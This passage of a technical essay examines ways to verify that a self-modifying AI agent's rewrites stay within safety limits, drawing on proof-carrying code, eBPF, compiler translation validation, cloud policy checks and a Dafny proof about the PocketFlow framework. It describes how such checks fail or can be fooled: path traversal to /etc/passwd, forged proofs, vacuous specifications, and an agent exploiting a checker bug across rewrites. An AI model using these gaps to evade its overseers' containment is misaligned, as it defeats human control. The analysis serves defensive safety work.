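For version 1, the generator begins with the last line, which opens `real` and so requires W(loc(real)). The test above it sends every path that fails W(real) to a refusal, and a refusal opens nothing. Before the test, the requirement is therefore W(real) ⟹ W(loc(real)). The line before that sets `real` to `resolve(path)`, so the generator substitutes one for the other. The result is that, for every path,

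W(resolve(path)) ⟹ W(loc(resolve(path)))

The axiom lets the agent replace loc(resolve(path)) with resolve(path). Both sides are then the same, and the proof is finished.

Version 2 has no `resolve` line, so there is nothing to substitute. Its condition is that, for every path,

W(path) ⟹ W(loc(path))

The path `/work/../etc/passwd` makes this false, because it satisfies the left side but not the right. If the policy's axioms are true, the agent can't prove the condition, so the company rejects version 2 without having to think of this path or the trick with links.

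The policy can also block good rewrites. Linux has a system call, `openat2`, that can refuse any path leading outside a chosen directory. A version 3 built on it would resolve each path only once, as the agent wanted. But the agent couldn't prove version 3 safe until the company added an axiom describing `openat2`. Someone has to extend the policy whenever agents find a new way of doing things safely, and a mistake in a new axiom could allow unsafe code to be proved safe.

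### Why checking is cheap and tampering fails

A prover has to choose among many rules at every step, and most choices don't lead to a proof. No procedure can determine, for every statement of this kind, whether a proof exists. A checker doesn't have to search, because each step of the proof names the rule it uses. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C.

The producer can also make the proof easier by adding a run-time check to the code. The `resolve` line in version 1 is such a check. It slows each call slightly and reduces the proof to one substitution.

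Tampering fails because the receiver derives the condition from the code it is about to run. Suppose the agent submits version 2 with the proof for version 1. That proof ends in a statement about `resolve(path)`, but the condition for version 2 doesn't mention `resolve`, so the checker rejects the pair. Altering the proof either breaks one of its steps or changes what it proves. Some changes to the code do pass the check, such as renaming the variable `real` or rewording the refusal message. The condition stays the same, so the old proof still proves it, and the altered code is still safe.

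A digital signature, by contrast, shows who sent the code but not what the code does. It would be of little use for a self-modifying agent, because the sender is always the agent, which can just as easily sign a bad rewrite.

The receiver still has to trust the checker, the logical rules, the condition generator and the precondition. It also has to trust that the processor behaves as the policy describes. Necula and Lee's description of the processor leaves out caches and timing, so their proofs don't rule out leaks through a program's running time.

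The generator is the easiest of these to overlook. If its author forgot that a Python program can also read a file by starting another program, the generator would place no requirement on the call that does this, and a scaffold that used the call to read the payroll file would pass. A generator should therefore reject any construct for which it has no rule. Writing the rules was manageable for a few Alpha instructions, but it is much harder for all of Python. A company that wants proofs about scaffolds would do well to require a small language for the parts that touch files and the network.

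### Linux analyses programs without a proof

Linux's successor to BPF, called eBPF, lets users load small programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and other tasks. The programs come without proofs, so a part of the kernel called the verifier must analyse each one at loading time and establish that it ends and stays within its permitted memory. For each register, the verifier tracks the range of possible values and which bits have known values.

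This method rejects some safe programs. In an example from *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. The verifier stores the second record's start and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and doesn't record that both depend on u. It then adds the two ranges, calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

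Programmers then adjust their C code or switch off compiler optimisations until the verifier accepts it. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) called such fixes brittle because they can fail when the compiler changes. *Rex*, a framework that relies on a safe programming language instead, attributes the problem to a mismatch between what the verifier requires and what the language leads developers to expect. An agent whose scaffold had to pass such a verifier would probably learn to write code in whatever style the verifier accepts.

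The verifier can also accept unsafe programs. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody has comprehensively examined whether the verifier's guarantees hold, and that its code changes with every kernel release. Researchers have proved parts of it correct, including the rules for tracking numbers. In 2024, more than 100 memory-related bugs were found in the eBPF subsystem, though the verifier is only one part of that subsystem.

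The speakers in 2021 wanted to freeze the verifier and have applications supply proofs instead. Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, kept the verifier and added proofs only where its analysis is too coarse. In the buffer example, the kernel pauses the analysis and writes down what would have to be true for the program to go wrong:

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800

It passes this formula to an ordinary process outside the kernel, where an automatic solver looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis. For this program, the proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which deal only with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. A related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler produce the proofs in advance. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects made thousands of previously rejected safe programs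 acceptable.

Sun (2025), in *bpf*, submitted the design to Linux's developers as a series of patches. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) described an alternative that replaces general-purpose proofs with a small certificate language designed for eBPF's rules.

Checking is still fast. Cai and colleagues measured about 12 to 13 microseconds each for 98.6% of the proofs. But Sun and Su's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, far more than Necula and Lee's five pages, partly because it has 50 rules, some of which involve long calculations. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it and showed that forged proofs could make it accept unsafe programs. Their replacement, Keel, is proved correct in Lean. It gave the same result as the old checker on all 1,588 program files they tested, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362, and checked proofs 1.3 times as fast overall.

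Even with Keel, the old verifier remains in the trusted base, because it determines when a proof is needed and generates the formula. If a bug makes it compute too narrow a range, it accepts an unsafe program without requiring a proof. Sun and Su's design reduces needless rejections but doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. Necula and Lee's design avoids this problem because every program needs a proof, and the generator that produces the condition is much simpler than an analyser.

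### Proofs with code from language models

*Vision Paper: Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies proof-carrying code to code that a language model writes. The user picks safety properties from a list, such as "no file path contains the pattern `..`", and the system attaches a matching precondition to every function that can touch the file system. The model writes its code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks that each call meets its precondition. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times. The guarantee depends on all the program's effects going through the listed functions.

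Their only test resembled the workspace rule. They asked GPT-4 for a function that appends a given file name to `/home/user/documents/`. GPT-4's plain Python answer accepted `../../etc/passwd`. Its Dafny answer passed the verifier on the first attempt, used about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents.

The Dafny result is weaker than it sounds, because the function has preconditions and is safe only if its caller has already ruled out dangerous names. Dafny makes a verified caller prove this, so a fully verified program must contain a real check somewhere. But the test covered only a single function, not the point where an outsider's text enters the program. Kamran and colleagues also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand. A ban on ".." doesn't stop links, so the company in the running example would need the stronger condition on loc(p).

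Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, proposed using proofs to contain an AI system. Under the rule described in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, the AI can affect the world only through code that it has proved correct against its overseers' specification. The specification has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs.

According to an attendee's notes on a June 2025 talk, *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the prototype didn't work well with the frontier models of the time, and Dougherty hoped that later ones would do better. The notes give no success rates, but they define the verification burden as the number of tokens used on the proof for each token used on the program.

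Other results from those months suggest that the prototype failed because models were bad at writing proofs. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes scores from VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but a successful proof for only 3.6%. Models now write proofs far better, as the verified lean-zip library shows, so the prototype's failure in 2025 is weak evidence against the approach today.

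Better models don't remove the other limits that Dougherty acknowledges. A very capable AI could probably still escape through side channels, such as timing, that the specification doesn't describe. Dougherty also thinks that proofs are feasible for pure functions, which only compute an output from an input, but a distant prospect for code with outside effects. That seems too pessimistic for access limits. Necula and Lee's table program wrote to kernel memory, and one condition on each write was enough. Similarly, a rule about when an email program may send is much easier to write than a full specification of what the program should do.

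### Proof-carrying skills

Agents increasingly load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Many skills come from strangers, and an agent can also write its own. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes that agents share code together with proofs, so that an agent receiving a new ability needn't trust its source.

The open-source framework enclawed implements a version of this for skills. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, starts from the manifest, a list of the capabilities that a skill declares, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The framework makes a person approve every irreversible action of an unverified skill, and asks less often as the skill's verification level rises. The highest level requires machine-checkable evidence of "capability containment". If D is the set of declared capabilities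 and C(τ) is the set that appears in a session τ, then every session must satisfy

C(τ) ⊆ D

Metere separates the scripts from the model. Scripts are ordinary programs, so a static analyser can compute a set of effects that includes everything they might do, and compare it with D. The model could request anything, so the framework intercepts each tool call and refuses those that need an undeclared capability. A third method searches all short sequences of calls for a violation. With ten capabilities, each call uses either one of the ten or something undeclared, so there are 11⁸, or about 210 million, sequences of eight calls. The skill and the evidence are stored together in a signed bundle, and the framework checks the evidence again at startup instead of relying on the signature.

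The design rightly limits the model at the interface through which it acts. But Metere describes a script's exact set of effects as computable for mainstream languages, which Rice's theorem rules out in general. An analyser can only overestimate the effects, and for a script that builds and runs new code, the safe estimate is often "anything", so the script would fail the check even if it were harmless. A check at startup also covers a skill only while it stays unchanged, so an agent that rewrites its skills during a session would need a new check after each rewrite.

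Capability containment is also coarser than the workspace rule, because the formula compares kinds of capability and ignores their arguments. Both versions of `read_file` use the capability to read files, so if the manifest declares it, both satisfy the formula, even when version 2 opens `/etc/passwd`. To exclude version 2, the manifest would have to specify the directory `/work`, and the analysis would have to determine which file each path refers to.

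## Compiler output and translation validation: checking each new version

In proof-carrying code, the receiver checks a new program without comparing it to an earlier version. But when an agent modifies itself, the company may already trust the previous version. If a checker could show that the new version behaves like the old one, every guarantee about the old version's behaviour would also apply to the new one. Compiler researchers have built checkers of this kind since the 1990s.

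### Verifying the compiler or checking what it produces

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into machine code. Most compilers also rearrange the program to make it faster, and they sometimes get this wrong. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, cite a study in which testers found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers.

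One remedy is to prove once that the compiler translates every program correctly. CompCert, a C compiler begun in 2005, has such a proof. The same testers found five defects in it, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. They found none in its code generator, despite a lot of effort.

But the proof applies to only one version of the compiler. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, point out that even a minor revision means redoing the proof, so verification tends to freeze a compiler's design. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* adds that full-scale optimising compilers are too large to verify this way and that their owners may want to keep the code private.

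Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation instead. After each compiler run, a separate program compares the input with the output, regardless of how the compiler produced it.

When an agent rewrites its scaffold, a language model takes the compiler's place, and nobody knows how to prove that a model always rewrites code correctly. There is no specification of what its weights should compute, the same request can produce different rewrites, and developers keep replacing the model. A validator avoids these problems because it compares only the old and new code, but it has to run on every version. Because of Rice's theorem, it will also fail to verify some correct rewrites.

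### Matching the steps of two programs

Pnueli and colleagues validated C code generated from SIGNAL, a language for control systems. Their example program reads a number, outputs each number from it down to 1, and then reads the next number. The C version does this in a loop, and each pass takes several instructions, so most of its intermediate states have no counterpart in the SIGNAL program. The validator compares the two programs at one point near the end of each pass, where the C variables hold exactly the values that the SIGNAL program has after one step.

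The relation it tries to prove is refinement: everything the new program can visibly do, the old one could do too. Let f be a function that maps each state s of the new program to a state of the old one. It must keep the visible inputs and outputs unchanged at the comparison point and treat them as absent everywhere else. Refinement then follows from two conditions:

s is a start state of the new program ⟹ f(s) is a start state of the old one

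s → s′ is a step of the new program ⟹ f(s) → f(s′) is a step of the old one

The second condition must hold for every state the new program can reach. The old program may stay in the same state while the new program takes a step, which allows for the new program's intermediate work. By induction, every run of the new program, however long, matches a run of the old one.

If the comparison succeeds, the validator writes a proof, which a small separate checker confirms. If the comparison fails, the validator produces a counterexample, a run in which the two programs behave differently.

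No algorithm can find a suitable f for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could construct it automatically because their compiler always lays out loops in the same way. They expected the method to work wherever one pass of a loop in the source corresponds to one pass in the output. A language model does not lay out loops in a fixed way when it rewrites a scaffold. However, the model could propose f itself, and a checker could test the two conditions without assuming the model is right.

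### A harmless rewrite of the file-reading tool

George Necula, who had introduced proof-carrying code with Peter Lee, applied the idea to GCC, the compiler that builds Linux. The validator that Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, describes compares the program before and after each of GCC's optimisation passes. It connects the two versions by a simulation relation, which is a set of triples

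(p, q, E)

Here p is a point in the old program, q is a point in the new one, and E is a list of equations between their variables. A triple is correct if the two programs behave equivalently whenever they start from p and q in states that satisfy E. They behave equivalently if they make the same function calls in the same order, with the same arguments and memory contents at each call, and return the same result.

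Suppose the agent from the running example tidies version 1 of `read_file` into version 4:

```
def read_file(path):
    target = resolve(path)
    if target.startswith("/work/"):
        return open(target).read()
    return "refused"
```

Two triples are enough to relate the versions. In the equations, `files` stands for the state of the file system.

| Point in version 1 | Point in version 4 | Equations |
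|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | path₁ = path₄, files₁ = files₄ |
| Before the test | Before the test | real = target, files₁ = files₄ |

To check the first row, the validator assumes that row's equations and follows both programs to the points in the second row. Both programs call `resolve` with the same path and the same files, so the calls return the same result and `real = target`. The call changes no files, so the other equation still holds.

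From the second row, version 1 refuses if `real` doesn't begin with `/work/`, and version 4 refuses if `target` doesn't. Since `real` and `target` are equal, either both programs return "refused", or both open the same path and return the same contents. The versions are therefore equivalent, and version 4 obeys the workspace rule because version 1 does.

A program with a loop needs a triple at some point inside the loop. The validator checks that one pass through the loop leads from that triple back to itself, and by induction the same holds for any number of passes.

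### What the GCC validator could match

Necula's validator had no help from GCC, so it had to guess the simulation relation from the two versions of the code. Necula ran it on 5,909 functions while GCC compiled itself, and on 2,627 functions while GCC compiled the Linux kernel.

The validator's success depended on how much a compiler pass rearranged the code. When GCC compiled itself, the validator failed to prove 0.01% of the required conditions after instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions, and 0.1% after register allocation, which decides where to store variables. It failed to prove 3.2% after loop optimisations and 3.5% after the pass that removes repeated calculations. Each unproved condition raises an alarm that a person has to investigate, even if the code is correct. For some optimisations, about one function in ten set off a false alarm.

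The validator detected two known GCC bugs. One was in loop unrolling, which replaces a loop with copies of its body. In that case, the validator raised three false alarms along with the real one, in a program of only 100 lines. False alarms would do less harm in a self-improving system than in a compiler, because the agent can discard a rewrite and try another. But if the validator rejects most useful rewrites, the agent will hardly improve.

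Necula's validator also makes some of the same assumptions as the compiler. In one example, a program writes to an array without checking that the position is within the array's bounds. GCC and the validator both assume that the write can't change a neighbouring variable. If that assumption is false, GCC can change the program's behaviour and the validator will accept the change. Something similar could happen if the same language model wrote both a scaffold and the axioms for checking it.

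### Matching seL4's machine code to its verified source

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 9,500 lines of C. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that this code does what its specification requires, but the proof covered the C text, and a processor runs machine code. Sewell and colleagues extended it to the 11,736 machine instructions that GCC produced.

The seL4 team first tried CompCert, a verified C compiler. Its proof and seL4's use different proof assistants and different formal definitions of C, so the two don't combine into one. Spinale (2025) also mentions in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* that CompCert's code runs slower than GCC's. Verified scaffold components could also have proofs that don't combine, since a proof that a tool is safe "if paths are resolved" is useful only if the component that resolves paths has a proof using the same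 definition of "resolved".

The validator translates the C code and the machine code into one simple language and compares them function by function. For each pair, an automatic solver searches for an input on which the C function runs without error but the machine code gives a different result or fails. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the functions match. Sewell and colleagues ran the comparison at two of GCC's optimisation levels.

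| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Comparison aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Proof time | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At GCC's optimization level 1, the validator matched every function that the original proof covered. Of the 26 aborted comparisons, 21 involved functions that control the hardware directly, which the original proof had also left out, and three involved nested loops. At level 2, GCC builds hardware operations into many more functions and restructures loops, and the loop changes caused most of the outright failures.

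The guarantee reduces speed, because system calls are 15–20% slower at level 1 than at level 2. Sewell and colleagues also edited parts of the kernel that the validator couldn't handle. For example, they simplified one function because its branches created too many paths for the solvers.

The comparison found no compiler bugs, but it showed that the proof and the compiler made different assumptions. GCC assumes that a program never uses the same memory as two different types of data at once. The original proof didn't account for this rule, so Sewell and colleagues had to strengthen the checks in their model of the C code.

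Translation validation still requires the kind of maintenance that makes verified compilers hard to change. Whenever the team switched to another version of GCC, they had to adjust the part of the tool that works out how the machine code uses the stack. By September 2025 the tool had fallen behind both seL4 and GCC, and Spinale was rebuilding it. He had finished the half that checks proofs but not the half that searches for them.

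Still, an outdated search can only fail to find a proof. It can't cause the checker to accept bad code.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists correct compilation for two processor types, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers the kernel's startup. For an agent, the equivalent gap would be an unverified script that launches the scaffold and sets up its sandbox.

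### An improved scaffold should behave differently

These validators all check that behaviour is preserved, which is the wrong goal for self-improvement. Necula's validator would have rejected the Darwin Gödel Machine's improved file editor because of the change that made it useful. The validator would also reject version 3 of `read_file`, which is safe but calls `openat2` where version 1 calls `resolve`.

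A weaker requirement fits better. Let Effects(v) be the set of everything that version v can do to the outside world, for any model output and any state of the file system. Let P be the set that the company's policy allows. The company then requires

Effects(v) ⊆ P

For a rule about order, such as approval before sending, both sets consist of whole sequences of events. Version 3 meets the requirement, but version 2 fails because its effects include reading `/etc/passwd`.

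A version that refuses every request also passes the inclusion check, so the check doesn't guarantee usefulness, which benchmarks can measure instead. If a rewrite makes the agent worse at its job, its scores drop and the developer can go back to an earlier version, but going back can't undo the leak of a payroll file. It therefore makes sense to require a proof that the new version stays within its safety limits, and only test scores for everything else.

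Checking a single property of the output has also worked for compilers. Touchstone, an earlier compiler by Necula and Lee, proved only that each program it produced was type-safe, which rules out certain misuses of memory. Necula reports that this exposed numerous bugs in Touchstone early on, some in code taken from mature compilers. He considers such a check too coarse to catch subtle optimisation errors, but verifying an access limit doesn't require a finer one.

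### Cloud tools that check for new access

Cloud providers already sell inclusion checks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers write access policies that state which users and programs may perform which actions on which resources. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced a tool that can determine whether an edited policy allows anything its previous version didn't. Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* documents a similar service.

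AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets users start and stop virtual machines if the machine's "owner" tag matches their user name. The new policy allows the same two actions without that condition. IAM Access Analyzer returns FAIL because some users could now stop other people's machines. A test in which users stop their own machines would pass under both policies.

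The tool can also compare a policy with a fixed reference policy, which acts as a ceiling. This suits a self-modifying agent better than limiting each version to its predecessor's permissions, because the agent can regain a permission it has dropped, as long as the ceiling allows it. If each version could do only what its predecessor could, any dropped permission would be lost permanently.

Another check looks for permissions that allow forbidden actions. In AWS's example, the forbidden list contains the action `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, and a developer adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*`. The check fails the edit because the asterisk covers every DynamoDB action that begins with "Delete". A text search for `dynamodb:DeleteTable` would have missed this permission.

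AWS suggests that security teams automatically approve conforming edits to access policies and review the rest by hand. Developers of self-modifying agents could do the same now for limits they keep in configuration files, such as the directories and network addresses a sandbox allows. Comparing access policies can be fully automatic because they have no loops and no variables that change as they run. Python code has both, so the agent would have to supply a proof for edits to the scaffold's code.

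Such a check also covers only the permissions a policy grants, not how the program uses them. A program allowed to read a directory could send the files to the wrong person while its policy stayed within the ceiling.

### Eighty rewrites

Inclusion holds over any number of versions. If each version's effects are a subset of its predecessor's, then

Effects(v₈₀) ⊆ Effects(v₇₉) ⊆ … ⊆ Effects(v₀) ⊆ P

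and the eightieth version is as safe as the first. With a fixed ceiling the chain isn't even needed, because the checker compares every version with P directly.

Small errors in testing add up instead. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking a limit without any test noticing, and that these chances are independent. Over 80 rewrites, the number in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the chance of at least one unnoticed break is

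1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. To bring this down to 1%, the chance per rewrite would have to fall to about 1 in 8,000.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's versions form a branching tree, so its best version has far fewer than 80 ancestors. With ten rewrites in its line of descent, the chance that at least one of them broke a limit is about 10%. But the system runs every version to score it, so a version that breaks a limit can do harm even if it has no descendants. The 55% figure is therefore the relevant one for a developer worried about the whole experiment.

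Small permitted losses can also add up over successive edits. The Infinity Machine accepts an edit if the new version scores no more than 0.03 below the current one. Ten successive edits could each pass this test and together lower the score by 0.3. To prevent this, a developer has to compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

Each honest rewrite brings a new risk that the tests will miss something, but not a new risk that the checker has a bug or an axiom is false. However, an agent that makes 80 attempts has 80 chances to find such a bug or false axiom, and once it finds one, it can exploit it in every later version.

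### Release gates and the model behind them

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) tries to preserve a fixed set of guarantees as an agent system called Antahkarana grows. The system must pass automatic tests before each release, and the tests for a new feature must be written before the feature itself. Some rules, which Soni calls standing invariants, apply to every release. The most important one is that the agent can act only through a control component that issues a single-use token for each approved action.

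Another invariant lets the system tighten its own policy but never loosen it without a person's approval. A program classifies each proposed change as tightening or loosening, regardless of how the agent describes it. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect automatically. This is an inclusion check on self-modification, although this part of the system can change only policy rules, not the code that enforces them.

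To check the control component, Soni wrote a small model of it, a simplified description with 291 reachable states. A program examined all of them and confirmed three properties:

- No action happens without a matching, unexpired token.
- No token works twice.
- An agent does nothing in the time steps after a supervisor pauses or stops it.

Soni also built broken versions of the model to show that the checker could detect violations. The checker found a way around the token requirement in 4 steps, a reused token in 5, and an action after a stop order in 8. Any developer could take this precaution with little effort. Before relying on a checker for the workspace rule, the company could submit version 2 of `read_file` and confirm that the checker rejects it.

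Six further releases added model serving, long-term memory, a tool-using agent, a way to abstain when uncertain, a harness for many sub-agents, and a loop for improving the system's abilities. The first needed no new invariants. The other five added new invariants and more broken models, and the checkers rejected all 40 broken models in the full collection. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. In one run on real hardware, the improvement loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected a change that only made the model more confident.

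Soni's main result is that the original safety properties held unchanged through all six releases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checker examines only the model, not the running code. If a release changes only the code, the checker explores the same 291 states and must return the same result. A new feature could bypass the control component, and the checker would still report that the properties hold.

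Soni checks the code against the model by replaying records of the system's actions through the model, which should reject any sequence it doesn't allow. The model accepted a million legal sequences and rejected one that bypassed the control component, but the legal sequences were synthetic and Soni wrote the bypass by hand. Monitors also sample the live system for violations. Soni acknowledges that these measures narrow the gap between model and code but don't close it, and that all the results come from his own tests.

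The workspace rule shows how much such a model can leave out. Suppose a model of `read_file` has two steps, "check the path" and "open the file", and requires the first to succeed before the second. Versions 1 and 2 both fit this model because both check the path before opening the file. When version 2 opens `/work/../etc/passwd`, the record contains a successful check followed by an open, so the replay accepts it. The replay could reject version 2 only if the model included what `resolve` does and how the operating system interprets a path.

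## PocketFlow: a proof about an agent framework's boundary

Soni's checker examined a small model of the control component, but nothing proved that the running code behaved like the model. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) narrow this gap for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They write the framework's central loop in Dafny, prove that it follows a policy, and use Dafny to compile the same source into the Python that runs. They know of no earlier deductive proof about an agent framework.

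According to its website, the PocketFlow framework is about 100 lines long and represents an agent as a graph. Each node does one simple task, such as calling a model, and labelled edges join the nodes. When a node finishes, it returns a label, and the framework's loop follows the edge with that label to the next node.

### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The proof makes no assumptions about how the model chooses what to do. In the Dafny source, the model is an external method that returns a value of type `Action`. The source specifies nothing else about the result, so Dafny has to check that the loop keeps to the policy for every value of that type. Verification researchers call leaving a value unconstrained in this way "havoc".

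Even if the model has worked out exactly how the framework operates and tries to get the payroll file, it still has to send an `Action`, and the proof covers every possible `Action`.

PocketFlow's verified interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent may read only paths under the workspace root.
- It may call only tools on an allowed list.
- It may take no further steps once it reaches a fixed limit.

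Each rule concerns only actions, their arguments and the framework's state. A rule against deceiving people couldn't take this form, so Moon and Varshney leave deception to other methods.

### Two transition systems and a refinement proof

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a transition system, which consists of states, start states and steps. Write

s —(a, e)→ s′

for a step in which the framework is in state s, receives action a, produces event e and ends up in state s′. An event is something that happens at the boundary, such as a file read. If the framework refuses an action, e is an empty event with no outside effect.

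The proof uses two such systems. The abstract system M briefly describes what the framework should do, and the concrete system I models the actual loop, including its nodes, history and step counter. Each has a policy, Π_M or Π_I, the set of events it may produce. A relation R connects states of I to states of M, and a relation Q connects events of I to events of M.

Dafny first proves that M is safe on its own. In every state M can reach, any action that arrives produces an event in Π_M. The proof is easy because M is small and has the policy built into its steps.

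Three refinement conditions then carry the result over to I:

- Start: every start state s of I has a start state m of M with R(s, m).
- Step: if R(s, m) and s —(a, e)→ s′, then M has a step m —(a, d)→ m′ with R(s′, m′) and Q(e, d).
- Policy: if Q(e, d) and d ∈ Π_M, then e ∈ Π_I.

The soundness theorem states that if M is safe and the three conditions hold, then for every sequence of actions, every event that I produces is in Π_I.

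To prove it, take any run of I. The start condition guarantees that its first state has a matching start state in M. For the first action, the step condition gives a step of M with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. Repeating this for each later action builds a run of M alongside the run of I. Every event in M's run is in Π_M because M is safe, so the policy condition implies that every matching event in I's run is in Π_I.

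The step condition would fail in some absurd states, such as one where the step counter has already passed its limit, so the proof includes an invariant that rules them out. Among other things, the invariant requires the counter to stay within the limit and the history's length to agree with the counter.

Pnueli and colleagues used the same kind of induction to show that compiled code behaves like its source. Moon and Varshney need only the weaker conclusion that I stays within a policy, which is the requirement Effects(v) ⊆ P from the discussion of improved scaffolds.

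### The read rule compares text

For the read rule, the step condition reduces to a few short cases. If the model requests a read, the loop tests whether the path lies under the workspace root. If the test fails, I produces an empty event, and so can M. If it succeeds, both produce a read of that path, which the policy allows. No other action produces a read.

The result looks like the workspace rule, but it is weaker. The final theorem in Dafny guarantees this about every path in the framework's record of reads:

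```
StartsWith(path, workspace_root)
```

As with version 2 of `read_file`, the path `/work/../etc/passwd` passes this test unless the runtime resolves paths before they reach the loop.

The method can catch this error if the company uses the condition on loc(p) and the axiom about `resolve` from the proof-carrying example. Dafny would then reject version 2. But the refinement proof succeeds with either rule, so nobody would learn from it that the change is needed.

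### Hiding the code from the specification writer

Writing two transition systems, two policies and the relations between them takes a lot of skilled work. Moon and Varshney used language models for most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs.

The pipeline has seven phases and is itself a PocketFlow graph. It first maps the agent's nodes and works out what each transition must guarantee. Next it writes an interface contract listing each node's input and output types. Then, for each path through the graph, it generates a specification and a proof, tests them, and runs Dafny. If Dafny rejects the proof, one phase classifies the failure and another tries to repair the proof. The repair phase may edit only the proof file, so it can't get a proof accepted by weakening the theorem.

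A model that can see the code might write a specification that merely restates what the code does. Any code satisfies a description of itself, so the proof would succeed and guarantee nothing. To prevent this, the model that writes the safety property P receives only the interface contract and a trusted template for properties. A later step receives the code as well, but by then P is locked. Moon and Varshney express the barrier in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

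MI(P; code | contract and template, model weights) = 0

The equation does not rule out two routes past the barrier. The pipeline derives the contract from the code, so the contract can carry a mistake in the code's interface across the barrier. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, so the model's weights may already contain it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often faulty code misleads a model that is writing specifications. They gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and the written requirements, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. The models produced 1,730 syntactically valid specifications. Of these, 185 allowed the wrong program to pass verification, and 111 of the 185 had adopted the program's mistake. Those 111 are about 6% of the valid specifications, which is too many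 for a safety policy, although the models ran with their reasoning modes off.

Hiding the code also makes specifications less likely to pass verification. For correct programs, 18% passed when the models received the requirement and the code, but only 9% passed when they received the requirement and the function's signature. Proofs about loops need details that only the code provides. Moon and Varshney avoid most of this drop by hiding the code from one step and providing it to the next.

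Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model reason from the requirement alone before reading the code. On the incorrect programs, this raised the number of correct specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. The model could still revise its initial reasoning once it read the code, so locking the property may be the more important part of the barrier.

### Three gates and an empty list

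Before the final check, each specification has to pass three gates:

- Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- Dafny must reject a version in which the pipeline has removed nearly all of the invariant and emptied the proofs of the lemmas. If this version passes, the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it holds without requiring anything of the code.
- Dafny must reject a version into which a model has inserted a plausible mistake.

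Tests for vacuity come from hardware design. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes Beer and colleagues, who reported that about 20% of the formulas in IBM's first verification runs were trivially true. In their experience, a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two example agents, with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. Every path passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Removing the barrier raised the cost by 25–56% because the specification writer then had to read the whole codebase.

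For the first agent, which reads files, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specifications included a few extra details from the code, but no specification was vacuous.

The second agent looks up documents before it answers. Its code keeps a list called `docs_read` and should add only documents from `allowed_docs`. The property template had neither field but had a similar pair, `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. With the barrier in place, the model recorded each document as a tool call and required it to be on the list of allowed tools. The names were confusing, but the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read.

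Without the barrier, the model saw that documents and tool calls were different things, and it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The rule to prove was

for every i < |tool_calls|: tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools

The list was always empty, so the rule held no matter what the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three gates.

The gates missed the problem because they alter only the proof file, which connects the two transition systems. Dafny correctly rejected the altered versions, but none of the gates tested whether `tool_calls` could ever contain anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list in the policy has at least one entry in some reachable state, which would have caught the problem in this specification. However, if the agent had also made one ordinary tool call, the list would have had an entry and the check would have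 passed, even though the rule would still not have covered the documents.

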